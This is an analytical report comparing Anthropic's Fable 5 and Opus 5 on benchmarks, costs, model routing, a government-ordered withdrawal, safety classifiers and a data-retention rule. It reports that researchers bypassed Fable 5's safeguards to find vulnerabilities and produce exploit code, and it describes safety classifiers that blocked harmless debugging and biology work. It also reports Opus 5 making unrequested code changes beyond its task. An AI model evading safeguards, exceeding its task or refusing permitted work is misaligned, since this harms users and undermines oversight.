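The selection of tests is a bigger concern. Anthropic picked the results in its launch materials, and it had a new model to sell. Artificial Analysis also worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 before its release. Opus 5's nine wins out of 13 may therefore overstate how often it would win on independently chosen tests.

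### When another model answered

Because of the safety fallback, many of Fable 5's scores partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. In Anthropic's own run of Frontier-Bench, the safety classifiers triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in 26 percent of Fable 5's trials and 4 percent of Opus 5's. Fable 5 scored 33.7 percent in that run, and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7 percent on its own.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how Fable 5 did without the interruptions. If the affected trials earned the same average reward as Opus 4.8 did on the whole test, Fable 5's average on the remaining 74 percent was

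(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 39 percent

The same calculation raises Opus 5 from 44.4 to about 45.5 percent. Its lead then shrinks from nearly 11 points to between 6 and 7, so the fallback explains perhaps four points of the original lead.

The estimate could be much too high or much too low. Fable 5 had often done part of the work before Opus 4.8 took over, and the classifiers may have stopped it mainly on unusually hard or easy tasks. If the interrupted trials had all scored zero, Fable 5's average on the rest would have been about 45.5 percent, and Opus 5's lead would almost disappear.

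Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so comparing the two gives another measure of the safeguards' effect. In figures collected by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the predecessor of Frontier-Bench, and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Mythos 5 led by only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, and the two tied on an earlier version of OSWorld. The safeguards evidently lowered Fable 5's scores on some kinds of work and had almost no effect on others. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Mythos 5 scored 59.0 percent, 2.7 points more than Opus 5, so the larger model is probably slightly better on that test despite the apparent tie between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

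Even without the safeguards, the larger model was not consistently better. With tools, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.821 to 0.678 on a test of reconstructing mechanical parts in code, scored by how well the shapes overlap. Mythos 5 was slightly better at reading specialized charts and long professional PDFs. In biology, Opus 5 was better at extending laboratory protocols, while Mythos 5 was better at finding errors in them.

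A score that includes the fallback is closer to what businesses received if their work triggered the classifiers about as often as the test did. It understates Fable 5's performance for a company whose work rarely triggered them. Testers who counted refusals as failures got very different results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.2 percent for Fable 5 with the fallback and 55.6 percent without it.

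### Long autonomous projects

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it claimed that the model's lead grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Anthropic was comparing it with older models because Opus 5 did not exist yet, and most of the evidence for Fable 5's performance on long tasks has the same limitation. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled without a fallback, against 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, by the developer Addy Osmani, describes the model finding a bug in video-call software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed. Both results are good evidence for the undisputed claim that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8.

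Anthropic provided the best evidence that the advantage survived Opus 5's launch. It wrote that Opus 5 still had "important limitations on long-running, autonomous research tasks" and that Mythos 5 remained stronger at this type of work in biology. It also judged Opus 5 to be no more capable than Fable 5 overall, even though Opus 5 scored higher on many tests. Anthropic made these statements in its assessment of how dangerous Opus 5 might be, where it had an incentive to understate the model's abilities. But the statements also weaken the case for buying a new product, and Anthropic could have made them vaguer.

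The published tests of longer work do not show Fable 5 ahead by much, if at all. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files, and Opus 5 led by 146 points. Most of its lead came from meeting objective criteria and from the quality of its analysis. On ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, over five sessions of up to a million tokens each. Opus 5 passed 83 percent of the hidden checks after one session and 93 percent after five, while Mythos 5 went from 84 to 93 percent.

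These tests are long for AI tests but short compared with the "days-long" work in Anthropic's description of Fable 5. Opus 5 averaged 36 minutes per AA-Briefcase task at max effort. A model that does well for half an hour may still lose track of its goal after a day, and these scores can't show whether Opus 5 does.

There is some evidence that Opus 5 does more than a task requires. On FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks, it got its best score, 53.4 percent, at medium effort, and its score fell at settings above high. Anthropic says that at the upper settings Opus 5 tended to make unrequested changes, such as reorganizing nearby code, which the test penalizes. A short instruction to stay within the task fixed most of the affected cases. A programmer who has to review the extra changes would probably also count them as a fault, even if the changes are good.

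Opus 5 can also spend too long checking its own work. Anthropic advises developers to remove the reminders to verify results that they wrote for older models, because these make Opus 5 check too much. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 took about 50 percent longer than Opus 4.8 at max effort and used 103 steps per task instead of 55. Its answers can also be long. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on doctors' questions, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 73.4 to 70.3 percent before a penalty for length but lost by 59.8 to 66.0 percent after it. This doesn't prove that Opus 5 was worse than Fable 5 on long projects, since the extra steps on AA-Briefcase came with much better results. Unnecessary steps still add up when nobody is supervising the model, though wasting a few minutes is less serious than changing the wrong part of a company's software.

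The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 5* that most tasks do not need the qualities of a model as large as Mythos. If he is right, both sets of evidence can be correct. Opus 5 could match or beat Fable 5 on nearly everything businesses commonly do, and Fable 5 could still be the better choice for a few unusually demanding projects.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index resembles such projects more than most tests do. Its 240 real freelance jobs, which include 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis, took the original professionals a median of 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of jobs where the AI's work is judged at least as good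 as the professional's.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 freelance jobs (15.8 percent) and Opus 4.8 completed 20 (8.3 percent). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier given Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent. That figure covered only the 218 jobs that the evaluators had scored before Anthropic withdrew the model, and it would have fallen to 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The center gave each model up to 24 hours per job and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. It also gave Fable 5 a larger budget than the other models to make up for its higher price.

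Opus 5 does not appear in these results. The next comparison between the two classes came in November, with their successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the new models as designed for "the most daunting technical challenges", and Anthropic's product page gives these automation rates:

| Model | Automation rate | Jobs out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
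| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many jobs as Opus 5.5, a difference far too large to be chance. This supports Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a week after the model's release, that it was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but was the model to use for difficult, complex or long tasks.

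Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 does not show that Fable 5 had a similar lead over Opus 5, because Fable 5.2 was seven weeks newer than Opus 5.5, whereas Fable 5 was more than six weeks older than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are a closer parallel, because the cheaper model was also the newer one. Opus 5.5 completed eight more jobs than Fable 5.1, which could be chance, but the result does not suggest that the more expensive class always wins.

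The scores of the other Opus models also don't show whether Opus 5 did better than Fable 5. If Opus 5 was better at these jobs than Opus 4.8 and worse than Opus 5.5, its automation rate would have been between 8.3 and 21.3 percent, assuming the tests were comparable. Fable 5's rate of 15.8 percent is near the middle of that range.

The index is also a poor measure of how long a model can keep working. The center found that models did not fail more often on jobs that had taken people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Fable 5.2's lead may therefore reflect the quality of its designs, videos and drawings more than an ability to work for a long time.

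The November results are a reason to be cautious about Opus 5's wins in July. Opus 5.5 rated slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects (1800 against 1785), but completed only about half as many freelance jobs. Fable 5 could therefore still have been better than Opus 5 at freelance jobs, even though Opus 5 led on AA-Briefcase.

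## What a finished task costs, and how companies divide work between models

On CursorBench 3.2, a programming test on which the two models scored within half a point of each other, the average task cost $17.32 with Fable 5 and $8.23 with Opus 5, close to the two-to-one ratio of their list prices. Other tests gave quite different ratios because the models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same work. In published comparisons, Opus 5 cost from just over a third to about three quarters as much as Fable 5.

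A model with a lower list price can still cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing between models automatically, found that an average query cost 29 percent more on the small model Qwen-3.5-9B than on GPT-5-nano, although Qwen had the lower list price. Qwen split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote more. Opus 5 and Fable 5 seem to split text the same way, since Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same token counts for the same tool instructions on both. Any difference in their token totals should come from how much each model reads, reasons and writes.

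### The cost of one attempt

At each step of an AI agent's work, most of the input is text that the model has already processed and can read from the cache. The cost of one attempt is

new input × input price + cache reads × cache price + output × output price

Storing text in the cache also costs something. For text that stays there for five minutes, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price.

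| Price per million tokens | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $5 | $10 |
| New input, stored for five minutes | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| Cache read | $0.50 | $1 |
| Output | $25 | $50 |

Caching can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose an agent sends a million tokens of input over a session and writes 15,000 tokens. The session costs $5.38 on Opus 5 without caching, but $2.90 on Fable 5 if a tenth of the input is new text written to the cache and the rest is read from it.

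Input also made up most of the bill on CursorBench. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* lists 61,838 tokens per task for Opus 5 at max effort and 103,525 for Fable 5. Even at the output price, the highest rate, those tokens would cost only $1.55 and $5.18, so the remaining $6.68 and $12.14 must be input and caching. Fable 5 evidently produced more output but used slightly less input, perhaps because it took 72 steps per task, compared with 78 for Opus 5. These differences partly offset each other, which kept Fable 5's total cost close to twice that of Opus 5.

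### Failed attempts and review

A company that pays for an attempt does not necessarily get a usable result. Someone has to check the work, and failures cost as much as successes. The cost per completed task is therefore

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate because a model that succeeds half the time, for example, needs two attempts on average. This assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. The assumption is unnecessary for a large batch of tasks that are each tried once, because the formula then gives the total bill divided by the number of tasks solved.

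With checking left out, 100 CursorBench tasks at max effort cost $823 on Opus 5, which solved 70 percent of them, and $1,732 on Fable 5, which solved 70.5 percent:

- Opus 5: 8.23 ÷ 0.700 ≈ $11.76 per solved task
- Fable 5: 17.32 ÷ 0.705 ≈ $24.57 per solved task

Cursor calculated the costs from published prices, including caching, so a customer with a negotiated discount would have paid less for both.

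### What more effort buys

A solved task costs much less at lower effort settings. The last column for each model shows the result of the same division for the rest of Cursor's results.

| Effort | Opus 5 score | Cost per task | Per solved task | Fable 5 score | Cost per task | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 70.0% | $8.23 | $11.76 | 70.5% | $17.32 | $24.57 |
| Xhigh | 69.3% | $7.35 | $10.61 | 68.4% | $11.73 | $17.15 |
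| High | 66.7% | $3.91 | $5.86 | 66.5% | $8.77 | $13.19 |
| Medium | 64.3% | $3.29 | $5.12 | 65.2% | $6.80 | $10.43 |
| Low | 62.8% | $2.55 | $4.06 | 62.1% | $4.46 | $7.18 |

Raising Opus 5's effort from low to max more than tripled its token use and cost, and increased its score by 7.2 points. Each additional solved task cost about $35 between low and high effort, and about $131 between high and max.

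For four of Fable 5's five settings, Opus 5 had a setting that cost less and scored higher. The exception was max, where Fable 5 reached a score that Opus 5 could not match for less. On these figures, a company that did this sort of programming and was content with 70 percent had no reason to choose Fable 5.

Most of the extra output at higher settings is reasoning that the user may never see. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of spending on generated tokens across its tests of reasoning models. It also found that higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy. In its guide for developers moving to Opus 5, Anthropic warns that max effort can lead to overthinking on simple tasks.

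### When the more expensive model pays

Fable 5's half-point lead at max effort would justify its price only for very valuable tasks. An attempt cost $9.09 more and was 0.005 more likely to succeed, so Fable 5 was the better buy only if a solved task was worth more than

9.09 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $1,818

That would pay for 18 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. Cursor cautions that small differences in score may not be statistically meaningful, so the lead may not exist. If it doesn't, no task would be valuable enough to justify the extra cost.

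The answer changes quickly if the gap in success rates is larger. The table holds both costs and Fable 5's score fixed and lowers Opus 5's score. The last column shows how much checking an attempt must cost before Fable 5 becomes cheaper per completed task.

| Fable 5's lead | Fable 5 pays if a solved task is worth more than | Fable 5 is cheaper per completed task if a check costs more than |
|---|---|---|
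| 0.5 points | $1,818 | $1,264 |
| 5 points | $182 | $111 |
| 10 points | $91 | $47 |
| 20 points | $45 | $15 |

Checking costs the same whichever model did the work, so it makes the difference in token prices less important and failures more expensive. If a programmer spends half an hour checking each attempt, at a cost of $50, a completed CursorBench task costs about $83 with Opus 5 and $95 with Fable 5. Fable 5 then costs only 15 percent more, compared with more than twice as much when checking is left out. With a ten-point lead over Opus 5, it would be slightly cheaper. A company that reviews everything closely therefore has good reason to pay for a better model, if it is better at that company's work.

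The same calculation is less favorable to Opus with the newer models, but it depends heavily on the settings. In Cursor's harder CursorBench 4.1, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 61.3 to 58.1 percent at max effort but costs $48.11 per task against $11.88, so a solved task has to be worth about $1,130 to justify Fable's extra cost. At medium effort the figure is only about $51, because Fable 5.2 leads by more than four points and costs $2.16 more. But a buyer who compares the two only at the same setting would miss that Opus 5.5 at high effort scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 at medium and costs less, at $3.87 per task against $5.01.

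### Trying Opus 5 first

A company does not have to choose one model for everything. It can give each task to Opus 5 and pass only the failures to Fable 5, an arrangement that engineers call a cascade. If it can detect failures for free, and Fable 5 costs its usual amount on them, the average CursorBench task costs

8.23 + 0.30 × 17.32 ≈ $13.43

This is $3.89 less than using Fable 5 for everything, and the success rate should be at least as high, since one model or the other solves every task that Fable 5 would have solved alone. But it is $5.20 more than using Opus 5 alone, so the second attempt has to solve enough of the failures to justify the extra cost. If Fable 5 solved a third of them, each additional solved task would cost about $52, compared with $1,818 for switching to Fable 5 completely.

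*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) finds that such a scheme requires a first model that solves many of the tasks and is much cheaper than the second. At the CursorBench prices, Opus 5 has to solve at least 48 percent of the tasks ($8.23 ÷ $17.32) for the scheme to save money. The tasks that Opus 5 fails are likely to be harder than average and may take Fable 5 longer. The saving disappears if those tasks cost more than about $30 each on Fable 5.

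The least realistic assumption is that detecting failures costs nothing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models as code reviewers and found none reliable. Lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. Out of 100 tasks attempted by Opus 5, a strict reviewer would send Fable 5 all 30 failures and also 35 of the 70 successes. The cascade would then cost $19.49 per task, more than using Fable 5 alone.

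A lenient reviewer makes the cascade look cheaper than it is. If the reviewer missed two thirds of Opus 5's failures, the company would pay for Fable 5 on only ten tasks in 100, and the AI bill would fall to $9.96 per task, but the company would also accept 20 wrong results from Opus 5. Sending every task to Fable 5 would not avoid the problem, because it fails almost as often and someone has to check its work too.

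Accepted mistakes can also cause later work to fail. In the same paper's experiments, each request built on code an agent had written earlier. One unverified mistake in that code raised the failure rate of the next request by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling it, and each further mistake roughly doubled the odds of failure. The agents' own tests hardly helped. When someone had verified the earlier code, it was almost as easy to build on as code written by a human.

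Better models may make checking harder. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that more capable models made subtler and more convincing errors, and that cheaper checkers caught fewer of them. Its experiments used small Qwen models on mathematics problems, so the effect may be larger or smaller for Opus 5. Software teams also have checks that don't rely on another model's judgment, such as existing tests and whether the program runs.

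### Costs on other tests

Opus 5's cost advantage was larger in Anthropic's own comparison on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, where it beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost. Its lower price per token would only halve the cost, so Opus 5 must also have used fewer tokens, probably because it could beat that result at a lower effort setting. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 kept its wide lead over the next-best model on AutomationBench when the two were compared at the same cost per task.

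Artificial Analysis found a much smaller saving. The average task in its Intelligence Index cost $2.03 with Opus 5 and $2.75 with Fable 5, both at max effort, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 was therefore only 26 percent cheaper per task, even though its price per token was half that of Fable 5. If the mix of input, output and caching was similar, Opus 5 would have used nearly one and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.

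GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than either, at $1.54, and scored one point below Fable 5 on the index. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work done through a command line, Sol was about 40 percent cheaper than Fable 5 and had a similar pass rate. Replacing Fable 5 with Opus 5 therefore saved money, but Opus 5 was not a cheap model, and a company willing to leave Anthropic could save more.

Opus 5 could raise costs for companies that already used Opus 4.8. The two had the same list price, but on CursorBench at high effort, the default for both, a task cost $3.91 with Opus 5 and $3.15 with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 solved many more tasks, yet each solved task still cost slightly more ($5.86 against $5.43). *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale*, by Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues, reports that the software company Databricks also found Opus 5 more expensive than Opus 4.8 in its own evaluation. A lower effort setting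 could have avoided the extra cost on CursorBench, where Opus 5 at low effort scored higher than Opus 4.8 at max effort for less than half the cost.

### Model routing

Model routing means sending each request to a model suited to that kind of work, often the cheapest one that is good enough. A company can write the rules itself or use a router, software that chooses the model automatically. Interest grew in 2026 as agents that ran for hours produced unexpectedly large bills. *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026) reported savings of up to 30 percent. In the same article, Tomás Hernando Kofman, whose company Not Diamond sells a router, warned that a small model can end up costing more because it may take longer to do the same work.

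Fable 5's price made some developers think for the first time about which model to use for each task. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Drew Breunig recalled that each new model had previously cost no more than the last, so there was little point in optimizing. He wrote that Fable 5 was "incredible" but expensive, and that Opus was good enough for most code, "so we started to think about what work went where".

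*Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, describes a router that Databricks developed. A small, fast model labels each programming task from its description, for example by which part of the system has to change and how localized the fix looks. The router starts from a medium-sized model and uses the labels to move up to a more expensive one or down to a cheaper one. Databricks reports that on its internal tasks, the router did better than any single model and cost 65 percent as much per task as Opus 5. Databricks promotes the router to other companies, so it had an interest in a good result.

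The router chooses a model once, at the start of a session, because switching midway loses the cache. If a session on Fable 5 has built up 200,000 tokens of context, rereading them costs $0.20 on Fable 5, whereas storing them as new input on Opus 5 costs $1.25. If each turn also produces 2,000 tokens of output, the switch pays for itself only after about seven more turns. The first choice therefore matters, but Mathur and colleagues concede that it is hard to get right, because developers often begin with a vague description of a symptom and reuse a session for new tasks of a different difficulty.

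Automated work is easier to divide between models. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026), and in August it described how it had since kept its spending stable. Uber chooses a model for each automated agent by cost per completed task, quality and reliability, according to Medisetty's *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026). For its code reviewer, Uber built a test from real code changes with known bugs. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that the most expensive open-weight model on that test cost $0.30 per review, while the leading labs' models cost $0.50 to $2.50.

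Uber also runs subagents on a cheaper model by default. The main model divides a larger task into well-defined parts for the subagents and evaluates their results. In interactive sessions, Uber sets reasoning effort to medium and compresses the conversation once it reaches 400,000 tokens. Because engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes, it keeps the cache for an hour instead.

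Weekly agent requests at Uber grew 9.4-fold from February to August, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. Gergely thinks the move to open-weight models is the biggest single reason. But Uber's most precise figures, a 34 percent fall in cost per 1,000 requests and a 52 percent fall in cost per session, come from a comparison that held the model constant. Those savings therefore came from changes such as better caching and lower effort, which a company could make without giving up its preferred model.

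AT&T reported a larger saving from routing. Gergely quotes The Information's report that the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56 percent while quality fell by 2 percent. AT&T's developers still used the newest models to write complex code but gave simpler jobs, such as summarizing code, to open-weight models.

### Switching costs and defaults

These savings depend on being able to switch models easily. On Vercel's gateway, switching takes one line of code. Vercel found that among the thousands of teams that processed more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four shifted at least a tenth of their model mix between the two months, and three in five shifted at least a quarter.

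Only some of that movement was an attempt to save money. A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 percent, but another quarter paid at least 20 percent more per token. Fable 5's return on July 1 also changed the mix. The figures show that large customers could move quickly, but cover too little of Opus 5's time on sale to show how many moved to it from Fable 5.

Wendell and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly design their models and coding tools together, so programmers who change models may also have to give up a familiar tool. Those who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 could stay in Claude Code, which ran both. The move was one of the easiest ways for an Anthropic customer to spend less per token.

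Many companies set a default model for their employees. In September, Ramp reported hearing from businesses that had done this company-wide to reduce the use of frontier models. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent. In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Kharazian said companies were increasingly using Sonnet and OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra. Ramp counts Opus as a frontier model too, so these defaults took work away from both Opus 5 and Fable 5.

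A default can be effective even when employees can override it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described a software company with more than 10,000 employees whose coding tool starts with Sonnet and does not save a developer's choice of another model. The crypto exchange Coinbase experimented with the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 as defaults. Its chief executive said that this, together with routing and other changes, cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, according to a summary by Kilo, which makes coding tools.

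Companies have been more reluctant to impose hard spending limits, because a developer who reaches one can no longer use AI. Wendell and colleagues describe a milder rule: a developer who passes a spending threshold must get approval or continue on a cheaper model. With the same mix of tokens, a developer on Fable 5 reaches the threshold after half as many tokens as one on Opus 5, so these rules move work off Fable 5 first.

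## How withdrawal, safety filters and data rules limited Fable 5

Companies had reasons besides price to avoid Fable 5. In its first eleven weeks, the US government forced the model off the market for 18 days, safety classifiers interrupted ordinary programming work, and Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Many subscribers also had to pay extra to use the model. Opus 5 avoided most of these problems. By August the withdrawal probably mattered little. The classifiers and the data rule probably mattered more, but nobody has published how much business Fable 5 lost because of either one.

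### Eighteen days off the market

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

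Customers had almost no time to prepare. Willison (2026) ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the letter arrived, and the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Customers lost their strongest model but could still use Anthropic's other models.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier to block the technique.

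On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and developer platform the next day. Companies that bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

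The withdrawal hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth had rebounded by the time of the Financial Times article. Analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty had come to matter less than price and performance in customers' choice of model, and that worries about new restrictions had faded since the relaunch. These are impressions from people who follow the company or own part of it, and Hammond cited no customer survey to support them.

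But other evidence points the same way. On Vercel's gateway, use of Fable 5 recovered almost immediately, and most of the teams using it were new. Ramp's figure of 11.4 percent covers roughly the month after the relaunch, so the withdrawal could have lowered it only indirectly, by making companies wary or delaying their tests.

The delay may have been the more serious of the two. Fable 5 launched 45 days before Opus 5, but the withdrawal made it unavailable for 18 of those days. A large company that needs a month or two to test and approve a new model could still have been testing Fable 5 when Opus 5, a similar model, came out at half the price.

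### Why harmless code set off the classifiers

Fable 5's classifiers check the model's output and everything it reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice when a fallback happens. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Companies that connect their own software to Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request ends without an answer.

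Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, even though many of them were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Debugging is often hard to distinguish from an attack, because both start with searching code for mistakes. Anthropic said the technique behind the government's order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A classifier that reliably blocks such requests will also stop some programmers who want to fix their own code. The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic conceded that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

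The best measure of the damage is Fable 5's ten-point drop on the programming test APEX-SWE. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows that nearly all of the loss came from Observability tasks, in which a model diagnoses a fault from data that running software produces. Fable 5's score on Integration tasks, which are more about building software, fell only slightly. Its score on APEX-Agents, which tests professional-services work, barely changed.

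| Mercor's tests | June | After July 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, average of the two | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

If the classifier caused the whole drop in Observability, at least 19 of every 100 attempts failed because of it when they would otherwise have succeeded. It would have interrupted even more attempts than that, because Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks and presumably solved some of them. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure is an average over all kinds of work and predates the stricter classifier. A team that mostly did debugging could have triggered the classifiers several times as often.

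Anthropic restricted biology even more tightly, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. On August 7, two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update, so a drug company could use Fable 5 for its spreadsheets but not for most of its research.

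Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. This matches the company's own run of Frontier-Bench, in which classifiers interrupted 26 percent of Fable 5's trials and 4 percent of Opus 5's. The classifiers let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocked riskier work, such as scanning compiled programs, testing a system by trying to break into it, and writing exploits. Anthropic could be more lenient because Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning a vulnerability into an attack.

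*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5's two-stage safety check. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the exchange.

### What fallbacks did to the spending figures

Each fallback also moved money from Fable 5 to Opus, because Anthropic charges the Opus model's price for the replacement answer. Cybersecurity fallbacks went to Opus 4.8, but from July 24 biology fallbacks went to Opus 5, so a small part of Opus 5's sales came from customers who had asked for Fable 5.

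Fallbacks probably had a small direct effect on Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's models, which was 11.4 percent. If they cut spending on Fable 5 by 5 percent, its share would have been about 12 percent without them. If they cut it by 20 percent, its share would have been about 14 percent.

Fallbacks are also unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead in Ramp's sample in late July. Average daily spending on Fable 5 was about 41 percent lower than on Opus 5, so Fable 5 would have had to lose about 41 percent of its potential sales to fallbacks to account for the whole difference. But Opus 5's lead in Vantage's August data was much smaller, and a loss of 10 percent would have been enough to explain it. Vantage's sample probably contains many programmers who use coding agents, so fallbacks could have put Opus 5 ahead there.

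These estimates leave out companies that tried Fable 5, got tired of the interruptions and stopped using it. Their lost spending does not appear as fallbacks, and there is no published estimate of it.

### Who imposed the 30-day rule

Companies using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider store everything they sent to the model and all its answers for 30 days. Opus 5 had no such requirement for general access. Hammond reported in the Financial Times that Ramp's economist Kharazian thought data retention rules "imposed by the Trump administration" had hampered Fable 5's adoption.

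Anthropic imposed the rule itself. It announced the policy on June 9 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), three days before the government's order, which concerned users' nationality, not data storage. On June 12 it described the rule as "a policy change that carries real costs for us with customers". None of its explanations mentions a government demand. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* also attributed the policy to Anthropic. Hammond paraphrased Kharazian on this point, so it's unclear which of them got the rule's origin wrong. The error does not affect Kharazian's claim that the rule put customers off.

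Anthropic said it made the rule because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request to find one that gets through, and a system that deletes each request immediately cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. It also limited human access, mainly to conversations that its automated systems had flagged, and logged all such access.

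The rule changed nothing for most customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it affected only organizations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. These organizations could turn on retention for some of their work and keep zero retention for the rest. A bank, for example, could let programmers use Fable 5 on an internal tool while keeping client files away from the model.

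For sensitive work, though, the rule was a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another firm store its data must notify its own customers and update contracts. Many companies also restrict who may see confidential legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The rule was also why Fable 5 had no score on ARC-AGI-3.

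The complaints came from important customers. Anthropic discussed a replacement for the rule with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and with every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It then built a free system that lets companies keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic probably would not have done this if the rule had caused only a minor loss of sales.

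The effect in Ramp's sample could still have been modest, since many of Ramp's customers are small businesses that probably never asked for zero retention. Anthropic has not published how much of its revenue comes from customers that did. If those customers made up a fifth of the sample's spending on Anthropic's models and bought no Fable 5, the model's share of other customers' spending on Anthropic's models was about 14 percent. If they made up two fifths, it was 19 percent. Each figure is an upper estimate for its case, because some customers that asked for zero retention probably accepted retention for part of their work.

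Kharazian's August letter attributed Fable 5's low share entirely to its price and did not mention data retention. But the letter shows only that companies bought little of an expensive model, which they would also have done if their lawyers had told them not to use it.

### Subscription limits and defaults

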